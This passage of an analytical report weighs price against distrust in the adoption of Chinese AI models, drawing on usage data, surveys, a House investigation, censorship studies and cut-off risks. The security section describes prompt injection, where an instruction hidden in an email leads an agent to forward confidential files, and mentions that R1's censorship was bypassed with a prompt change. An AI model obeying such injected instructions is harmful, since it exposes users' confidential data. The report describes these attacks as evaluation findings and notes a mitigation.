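Suppose A is only $2 a month for a casual user. If both chatbots are free and equally good, S and Q are zero and she chooses the American one, even though distrust this weak wouldn't affect the firm's choice. But if she keeps reaching the limits of the American chatbot's free version and would otherwise pay $20 a month, and a free Chinese chatbot meets her needs, the saving would easily outweigh her distrust.

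This could help explain why DeepSeek has few users in Europe, where free American chatbots are easy to get. But habit or a belief that ChatGPT is better would have the same effect, so low use doesn't prove that distrust is responsible.

### What developers and firms do

OpenRouter gives developers access to models from many companies and records which ones they use. In December 2025, it published a study of those records with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Over the previous year, Chinese open-weight models had handled about 13% of tokens in an average week and nearly 30% in some weeks. Their share was little more than 1% in late 2024.

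Cheap models have a smaller share of spending than of tokens. If Chinese models handle 30% of tokens at a tenth of their rivals' price, they receive only about 4% of the spending. OpenRouter's customers are also developers who want to switch models easily, so they probably care more about price than a bank with a long contract does.

Download figures leave out the leading American models, which aren't available to download. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, Chinese models made up about 17% of downloads in the year to August 2025 and American ones just under 16%, according to researchers from the site and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models on sharing platforms rose nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. These figures don't measure how much people use the models, since one developer may download the same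 model many times.

Individual companies give clearer reasons. Fortune reported in July that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had halved its AI spending by moving more of its employees to Kimi and GLM. DoorDash, a food delivery company, used Kimi for what its technology chief called "lower-level work". Fortune also reported that the German manufacturer Siemens was experimenting with Chinese AI in its daily operations. Companies have more reason to publicise savings than to talk about Chinese models they tried and gave up on.

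Some companies probably use Chinese models without disclosing it. Nathan Lambert, a machine learning researcher, told The Wire China (2025) that the known examples were "just the tip of the iceberg" and that he had heard of many other prominent American startups training their own models on Chinese ones. That fits NPR's finding that many firms are wary of advertising their use of Chinese models.

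### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives, published an investigation of American companies' use of Chinese models. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. In the foreword, they write that American businesses are adopting the models because they are "inexpensive, customizable, and competitive with leading American systems" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

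IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on computers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, each costing at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so their use would not appear in any Chinese firm's sales.

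Anysphere built Composer 2, its main coding model, on Moonshot's Kimi. This became public only after an independent developer recognised Kimi. Programmers who chose Composer 2 for its price or quality before then could not have considered its Chinese origin, so their choice doesn't show whether they distrust Chinese AI.

Three companies are too few to show how common the practice is, and the report calls them "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb's use of Qwen and Anysphere's use of Kimi were already public before the inquiry began, which is presumably why the chairmen chose them. Airbnb has not switched entirely to Chinese AI, as Qwen is one of 13 models behind its customer service agent, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation.

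The chairmen also have a political interest. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and have the government support American open-weight models, and both proposals look more urgent if Chinese models are spreading quickly. In its announcement of the *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the House Select Committee on China accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times has the opposite interest. In its *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), experts call the inquiry politically driven and warn that it would raise American companies' costs. Both sides agree that the models save money, so that part of the report is probably right.

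The companies may not be ignoring the risks, though. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, as saying that companies will "ignore security and safety issues" to get a lower initial cost. But Airbnb runs Qwen on American computers, which the committees themselves say greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China. Airbnb's choice therefore shows that cost and performance outweighed whatever distrust remained after that precaution, but it doesn't show that the company would have sent its customers' messages to Alibaba to save money.

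The chairmen also argue that the low prices are temporary. They write that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses with state support, and that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. But Wallstreetcn reports that DeepSeek earns $400 million to $500 million a year from its API, with a gross margin of more than 50%. Both could be true, because gross margin leaves out the cost of research and training new models. If prices do rise, that would do little harm to companies that can switch models easily. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months, but it could drop most of the others almost immediately.

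DeepSeek's August price rise is a useful test of how much price matters, but nobody seems to have used it. If developers chose V4-Pro mainly for its price, many should have moved to other models within weeks, since its origin hadn't changed. OpenRouter's records from before and after the rise would show whether they did.

### Price in lower-income countries

Price should matter more where people have less money. A $20 subscription costs 0.4% of the income of someone who earns $5,000 a month and 13% of the income of someone who earns $150. In the formula for A, a lower income increases the effect of each dollar of price. Suppose the Chinese label lowers an assistant's chance of being picked by ten points in both a rich and a poor country. If an extra dollar of price lowers that chance by one point in the rich country and five in the poor one, then A is $10 in the first and $2 in the second.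 People in the poor country would accept a Chinese model for a smaller discount, even though they dislike the label just as much.

The evidence on consumers only partly supports the idea that a lower price outweighs distrust. DeepSeek may be popular in Africa partly because it is free, as Microsoft suggests, but people in Kenya and Nigeria can also use American chatbots for free. Price would explain DeepSeek's popularity only if African users often reached the limits of the free American versions and couldn't afford to pay for more.

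American companies can also charge less in poorer countries. In November 2025 OpenAI began giving new users in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, a plan that had cost 399 rupees (about $4.50) a month. Around the same time Google gave customers of Jio, an Indian phone company, 18 months of a paid Gemini plan. Offers like these can eliminate a Chinese chatbot's price advantage even if people's opinions of China and the United States stay the same.

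Developers are a better group to study than consumers because API prices are generally the same everywhere and free versions and phone defaults don't complicate the comparison. A startup in Nairobi pays the same price per token as one in San Francisco but usually earns much less from each customer. If cost determines which models developers choose, Chinese models should have a larger share of developers' use in Kenya than in the United States, and the difference should be greatest for the work that uses the most tokens. Counting each model's tokens by the developer's country would test this.

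### When buyers pay more

Many buyers pay more for American models. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per task on the current version of the Intelligence Index, and Anthropic sells it to companies that could use DeepSeek. But it also scores 65, far above any Chinese model in the October results. Jon Gordner of Comment.io also considered quality when he kept his American models. These cases count against the idea that buyers simply take the lowest price, but they fit the idea that buyers compare price with quality, as does DoorDash's decision to give Kimi the simpler work.

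Showing that distrust outweighed cost would require a buyer who tested two models, found the Chinese one cheaper and just as good for her work, and still bought the American or domestic one. The imaginary hospital in Milan did this, but well-documented real cases are hard to find, perhaps because companies have little reason to announce that they turned down a saving.

In 2012 a House committee warned that telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Small rural phone companies kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. The phone companies evidently valued avoiding the risk at less than their savings, but the country valued it at much more, because most of the harm from a national security failure would fall on others. The same may be true of AI. Even if companies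 always choose the cheaper model when left to themselves, a government can reasonably decide to pay to avoid the risk to everyone else.

AI companies also sell one form of reassurance directly. In June 2026 Anthropic charged 10% more for Claude Fable 5 when a customer wanted all processing done in the United States, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable*. A firm with a monthly bill of $10,000 would pay an extra $1,000. The offer suggests that some customers will pay that much to control where the processing happens, even though the maker and the model stay the same.

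## Do people object to the maker or to losing control of their data?

Someone who refuses to use DeepSeek may object to Chinese AI, or only to a company in China reading her questions. If she accepts the same model when it runs on a computer in her own country, she is mainly worried about her data.

### Most developers would use a Chinese model outside China

In the first half of 2025, Artificial Analysis asked people who use AI whether they would use models from Chinese companies. *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek* (Jiang, 2025) reports that 71% of respondents in the United States and 87% in the European Union were open to them. Across all regions, however, 55% were willing to use them only on infrastructure outside China, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Adoption Survey* (2025).

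These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the resistance depends on hosting. If exactly half of the American respondents set the condition and another 29% were not open to Chinese models, 79% would turn down a model that runs in China. Running it elsewhere would make it acceptable to 50 of those 79, or 63%. The same calculation for the European Union gives 50 out of 63, or 79%. If more than half set the condition in each place, both estimates are slightly too low.

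The respondents were an unusual group, though. Artificial Analysis ran the survey on its own website, which people visit to compare models' test scores and prices. Of the 1,036 respondents, 292 were in Europe, 252 in the United States, 86 in India, 73 in China and 333 elsewhere. More than half worked as engineers, technical staff or technical managers. Only 574 answered the question about Chinese models. If Americans made up the same share of those 574 as of the whole sample, about 140 of them answered it, and the 71% has a margin of error of seven or eight points from chance alone.

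A larger sample from the same website would still not represent the public. The site's visitors are likely to know that an open-weight model can run without connecting to its maker's servers, whereas most Americans in Verasight's 2026 survey hadn't heard of DeepSeek. People who don't know that one company can host a model made by another have no reason to distinguish between the two. The answers are also old, and Artificial Analysis does not appear to have published a newer edition.

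Some developers now say much the same in public. *Meet the American techies who don’t care where ‘good enough’ AI models come from* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) gives the example of Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, who switched to Kimi. But willingness to use Chinese models still far exceeds actual use. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that 5.8% of businesses that spent money on AI in June 2026 used platforms that serve other companies' models. Ramp considers this its best proxy for the use of open-source and Chinese models. The proxy probably misses companies that run a model on their own computers, but there would have to be a great many of them to close the gap.

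### What happens when a firm runs the model itself

Suppose a law firm in Vienna wants to use Qwen to summarise contracts. A technician downloads the model's parameters to the firm's server and installs a separate program to run the model. When a lawyer pastes in a contract, the text travels over the office network to the server, which computes a summary and sends it back. The technician could disconnect the server from the internet after the download, and the lawyers would notice no difference.

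Alibaba therefore never receives the contract, so the Chinese government can't make Alibaba hand it over. Alibaba also can't change the model overnight. If the firm rents a server instead, the hosting company has some of the powers Alibaba would have had.

| Concern | Maker's own app | Rented host in the user's country | User's own server |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker can read the data | Yes | No | No |
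| Another company can read the data | Possibly | Yes, the host | No |
| Somebody can cut off access at once | Yes, the maker | Yes, the host | No |
| A filter blocks some political questions | Often, with Chinese apps | Only if the host adds one | Only if the user adds one |
| The model learned in training to refuse or slant answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model has security weaknesses | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

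The French telecoms company Orange compares running a Chinese model on European computers to buying a painting in China and bringing it home, according to Marchandon, in *Analysis-US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*. The comparison is right about the data, as long as the server doesn't give the model a way to send anything out. An agent that can browse the web or write emails has such a way. But unlike a painting, a model answers questions and writes computer code, and the last two rows of the table are the same wherever it runs.

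### Political refusals travel with the model

Chinese rules require providers of AI services to prevent some political content, including anything that harms the nation's image. A company can comply by filtering questions and answers on its own servers, or by training the model to refuse. If someone else hosts the model, the company's filter no longer applies, but the trained refusals remain because they are part of the model's parameters.

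Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, a 2026 article in the journal PNAS Nexus, measured how often models refuse to answer questions about Chinese politics. They put 145 questions to four Chinese models and five American ones, generally asking each question 100 times. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 3% of the time. Asking in English reduced refusals, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

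Wrong answers may be worse than refusals because the user can't see that anything is missing. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models that Pan and Xu checked for accuracy. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. On 30 less sensitive questions, the Chinese and American models refused at much more similar rates, so general caution or poor quality can't fully explain the larger gap on sensitive ones.

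Pan and Xu used the makers' APIs, however, so a filter could have caused some of the refusals, and three of their four Chinese models date from 2023. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of DeepSeek's R1, gives better evidence about whether the censorship is in the model's parameters. The researchers collected more than 10,000 questions that R1 censored and found that some of the censorship passed to other models trained on R1's answers. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests what models say about Taiwan, cites this as a sign that the censorship comes at least partly from training.

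The same researchers could bypass most of R1's censorship with a simple change to the prompt. A host can also retrain the model, as the American company Perplexity did with R1 in February 2025. So buyers with technical skill can remove many of the refusals if they know about them, but slanted answers are harder to find.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models the same political requests, set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. The Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the setting was China. They also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the request was for a peaceful gathering in support of the government. The difference between China and other settings also appeared in open-weight models, although the experiment could not establish whether each refusal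 came from the parameters or from a filter.

How much this matters depends on what the buyer does. Suppose a model refuses 36% of questions about Chinese politics, like DeepSeek in Pan and Xu's test. A phone company's help desk that gets 100,000 questions a day, one in 10,000 of them about Chinese politics, would see

100,000 × 0.0001 × 0.36 ≈ 4 refusals a day.

A news service with the same traffic, where one question in 20 is about Chinese politics, would see 1,800, too many to ignore. The phone company can reasonably ignore the problem, although it could occasionally get an unexpected refusal. For example, DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao.

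### An American or European maker does not guarantee neutral answers

Chinese censorship can also affect models that no Chinese company helped build. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in Nature, reports that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders when researchers asked in Chinese rather than English. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, says GPT-4o and Claude Opus were among them. This is probably because the models learn Chinese partly from state media. People who use an American model in Chinese therefore do not entirely escape Beijing's influence.

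European models also refuse to answer some political questions. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) compared how models responded to questions about political figures. France's Mistral, Russia's YandexGPT and China's Qwen refused significantly more often than the other models. Some of these refusals may not have been deliberate avoidance, because the researchers also counted answers stating that the model had no information about the person.

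This evidence weakens the case for judging a model's honesty by its maker's nationality alone, but does not remove it, because the Chinese models do much worse on questions about China. A buyer who cares about those questions has a good reason, unrelated to disliking China, to avoid these models wherever they run.

### Security weaknesses are harder to rule out

Nobody can read a model's billions of parameters the way a programmer can read ordinary software, line by line. A buyer can't be certain, then, that training hasn't left a weakness in the model, by accident or on purpose. She can test the model, but a test only finds the weaknesses somebody thought to look for.

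In its September 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those running on American models to follow malicious instructions intended to divert them from their task. If a criminal hid such an instruction in an email, an agent that read it might forward confidential files, whether the server was in Beijing or Vienna. The result is evidence that the model is easy to trick, not of a Chinese plot, and it may not apply to newer models. A host can limit the damage by restricting which files an agent can open and where it can send them.

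### American services are harder to move

European customers can't put ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini through the same test, because they can't download the models. They can often ask for processing in a European data centre, but the company in charge is still American. Under the CLOUD Act, a US law of 2018, American authorities with a valid legal order can demand data that an American company controls, even if the company stores it abroad. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to the US authorities without French approval. He added that this had never happened.

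German companies seem to distinguish between foreign makers and foreign data centres. Bitkom, the German digital industry's trade association, asked firms with at least 20 employees about both, and firms could name several countries. The first column of figures comes from its *Durchbruch bei Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025) and the other two from its *Unternehmen wollen Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (2026).

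| Country | Would prefer its AI makers, 2025 | Would prefer its data centres, 2026 | Rule out its data centres, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 51% | 12% | 51% |
| Japan | 43% | 9% | 60% |
| France | 38% | 23% | 17% |
| Britain | 37% | 14% | 32% |
| India | 22% | 5% | 73% |
| China | 18% | 1% | 94% |

Outside the EU, firms liked each country's AI makers better than its data centres. The gap is large even for Japan, which hardly anyone in Germany regards as a threat. Germany got 93% for its AI makers and 100% for its data centres. The other EU countries, as a group, got 40% for makers and 68% for data centres, which makes sense if firms mainly want their data under EU law.

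The comparison is rough because the first question was about AI and the second about cloud services in general, and opinion of the United States fell in the year between them. Firms may also have named American AI makers because they knew of few others. Still, dislike of China alone would not easily explain why 18% of German firms favoured Chinese AI makers but only 1% favoured Chinese data centres.

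German firms seem to want protection from foreign access, but few will pay much for it. For *Deutsche Cloud* (2026), Bitkom asked them about a cloud service that would process data only in Germany and shield it from foreign access. It found that 37% would use one even if it had drawbacks, up from 27% a year earlier. But only 12% would accept a price 10% to 20% higher, and 58% rejected any drawback on principle. Most firms would apparently pay less than an extra 10% to avoid foreign access to their data.

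In the same survey, 71% of firms used American cloud providers but only 8% preferred them, a wider gap than price alone would suggest. 43% said that no European provider was equivalent. Among firms that used or planned to use the cloud, 59% named the difficulty of moving data as an obstacle to switching.

### People ask for domestic AI and use ChatGPT

Germans gave similar answers. In a survey by Bitkom (2026), 72% said Germany was too dependent on the United States for AI, and 67% said they would like to use a German AI. Yet 71% of those who used AI used ChatGPT, and 50% used Gemini. As in the Public First poll, respondents could state a preference without giving anything up.

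If control over data decides what companies buy, Mistral should benefit, because it falls under EU law and publishes many models that firms can run themselves. But Bitkom's *KI aus China?* (2026) reports that in a summer 2026 survey of 603 German firms, none of those using AI said they used Mistral. Quality is one possible reason. Octave Klaba, the head of the French hosting company OVHcloud, told Reuters that European open models were "not impressive" and that only Chinese ones were left in open source.

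If Klaba is right, a European firm that wants the best model it can fully control has to choose a Chinese one. Marchandon reports that Siemens uses the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen alongside American and European ones. The French company ChapsVision also uses Qwen, although it has won government contracts in France and Germany to replace the American company Palantir. These firms apparently try to avoid depending on one foreign power by using products from several.

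### The June cut-off alarmed Europe

Local hosting also protects a buyer from losing access, as foreign users of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did in June 2026. Anthropic received an order to block foreign users on the afternoon of Friday 12 June, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The order didn't specify the security concern. The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026) reports that it covered foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic shut the models down worldwide until 1 July.

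The withdrawal probably did little practical damage. Fable 5 had been widely available for less than a week, so few firms could have come to depend on it. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* argues that most work in the European economy didn't require the withdrawn models, and that OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 was still available.

People were more worried about the precedent. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), published three days later, called the order a further step towards making such cut-offs normal. In *Keeping Europe's Technological Choices Open*, Ballesteros and Lundblad (2026) wrote of access to the best AI becoming a geopolitical switch. The Decoder reported that researchers disagreed about what to do next. Some wanted huge joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe couldn't compete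 and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

Contracts may not help much if the rules are secret. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the administration's policy as a licensing system in practice. The administration reportedly completed a framework for the most advanced models in early August but declined to publish it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A German manufacturer therefore can't read the rules that might one day cut it off from a supplier.

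### Did the cut-off change what companies buy?

The executives who spoke to Reuters the following week said they already used models from several countries. Orange said the order showed Europe needed AI that would "never be switched off on a whim". These are opinions from companies that had mostly chosen their policy before June. Surveys from before and after the order are better evidence of whether other firms followed.

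| Survey | When the interviews took place | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 155 managers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland | December 2025 to January 2026 | 83% thought a cut-off by a cloud provider realistic, and 57% had an exit strategy |
| Bitkom on cloud services, 603 German firms | 30 March to 17 May 2026 | 64% of cloud users felt that US policy forced them to rethink their plans, up from 50% |
| Bitkom on AI, 603 German firms | 6 July to 16 August 2026 | 76% of firms with AI used ChatGPT, up from 70%; 2% used DeepSeek and 1% Qwen |

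The first row comes from heise online's *Cloud dependency*. The first two surveys ended before the order, so concern about American suppliers was already widespread and rising by then. The third began three weeks after the order and found more use of ChatGPT than a year earlier. The six-point rise could be chance, because perhaps only 200 to 300 firms in each year's survey used AI. But the survey would have detected a large move away from American AI, and it found none.

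Two months is a short time for a company to replace software, though. Only 3% of the firms with AI used Claude, so most had lost nothing in June. The survey would also have missed Chinese models hidden inside other software.

Other German evidence suggests more worry than action. European Cloud (2026) reports a survey by the economic research institute ifo in which nearly nine in ten firms used American digital services, but only 32% considered this dependence very risky. Of those aware of the risks, 42% planned no countermeasures. Firms that did act preferred cheap steps, such as switching to European or open-source products.

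A rise in the use of Chinese models after June would not by itself prove that the order caused it. Quartz reported that American companies had been sending more than 30% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models every week since early February, and lower prices are the obvious reason. To isolate the effect of the order, researchers could compare foreign customers with American ones, assuming that prices affected both alike. If fear of a cut-off mattered, foreign customers' use of models they can download should have risen faster than American customers' use after 12 June.

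### China's proposed export controls

Chinese models also carry a political risk. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or APIs. The draft exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

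Under these rules, a firm that has already downloaded Kimi could keep using it but would depend on Beijing's permission for later versions. An American cut-off takes away a working service immediately, whereas a Chinese one would leave the buyer with a model that gradually becomes outdated. That would still be a serious disadvantage because AI advances so quickly, but the buyer would have months to find a replacement.

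There is no good evidence that the Chinese proposal has changed foreign buyers' plans. It is less than two months old, still a draft, and relatively lenient toward open-source releases. Buyers would have more reason to react if a major Chinese company delayed or withheld a new open-weight model because of it.

### How much distrust remains after the data stays at home?

Developers in the Artificial Analysis survey who distrusted Chinese AI mostly objected to its being hosted in China. Of those who would have refused a model running in China, at least six in ten Americans and nearly eight in ten Europeans said they would accept it if it ran elsewhere. Siemens and ChapsVision actually use Chinese models, which makes the developers' answers more believable.

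This conclusion shouldn't be extended to all companies. Among German firms that use AI, 8% told Bitkom that they used Llama, the open-weight model from the American company Meta, compared with 2% for DeepSeek and 1% for Qwen. A firm can run any of the three on its own server, so control over data doesn't explain why Llama is more common. Llama is older, some respondents may have confused it with Meta's chatbot, and the percentages represent only a handful of firms. But the result is consistent with a preference against Chinese makers that persists even when firms can host the models themselves.

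It is unknown whether the general public objects more to the maker or to losing control of their data. In the experiment with the fictional ZhengheAI, Americans trusted the intentions of a Chinese chatbot slightly less. Some may have assumed that it would send their data to China. If so, part of the effect was a reaction to where the data would be hosted rather than to the chatbot's maker.

A conjoint experiment could settle the question by varying the maker and the location of the data separately. Let H be the loss of popularity caused by a Chinese rather than an American label when each chatbot stores data in its maker's country, and L the loss when both store it in the respondent's country. The share of the aversion that comes from data access is then

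1 − L / H.

If the Chinese label made people 20 percentage points less likely to choose a chatbot in the first case and six points less likely in the second, the share would be 70%. The remaining six points would include the effects of dislike of China, fear of biased answers and worries about security. Researchers could separate these by also telling some respondents that an independent laboratory had tested the model for censorship and security flaws.

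Even a result of 100% would not help DeepSeek's app in the short term. Someone in Nairobi who uses the app on her phone sends her questions to DeepSeek, and she is unlikely to buy a server to run the model herself. She could use the same model through a Kenyan company's app if such an app existed and she knew about it.
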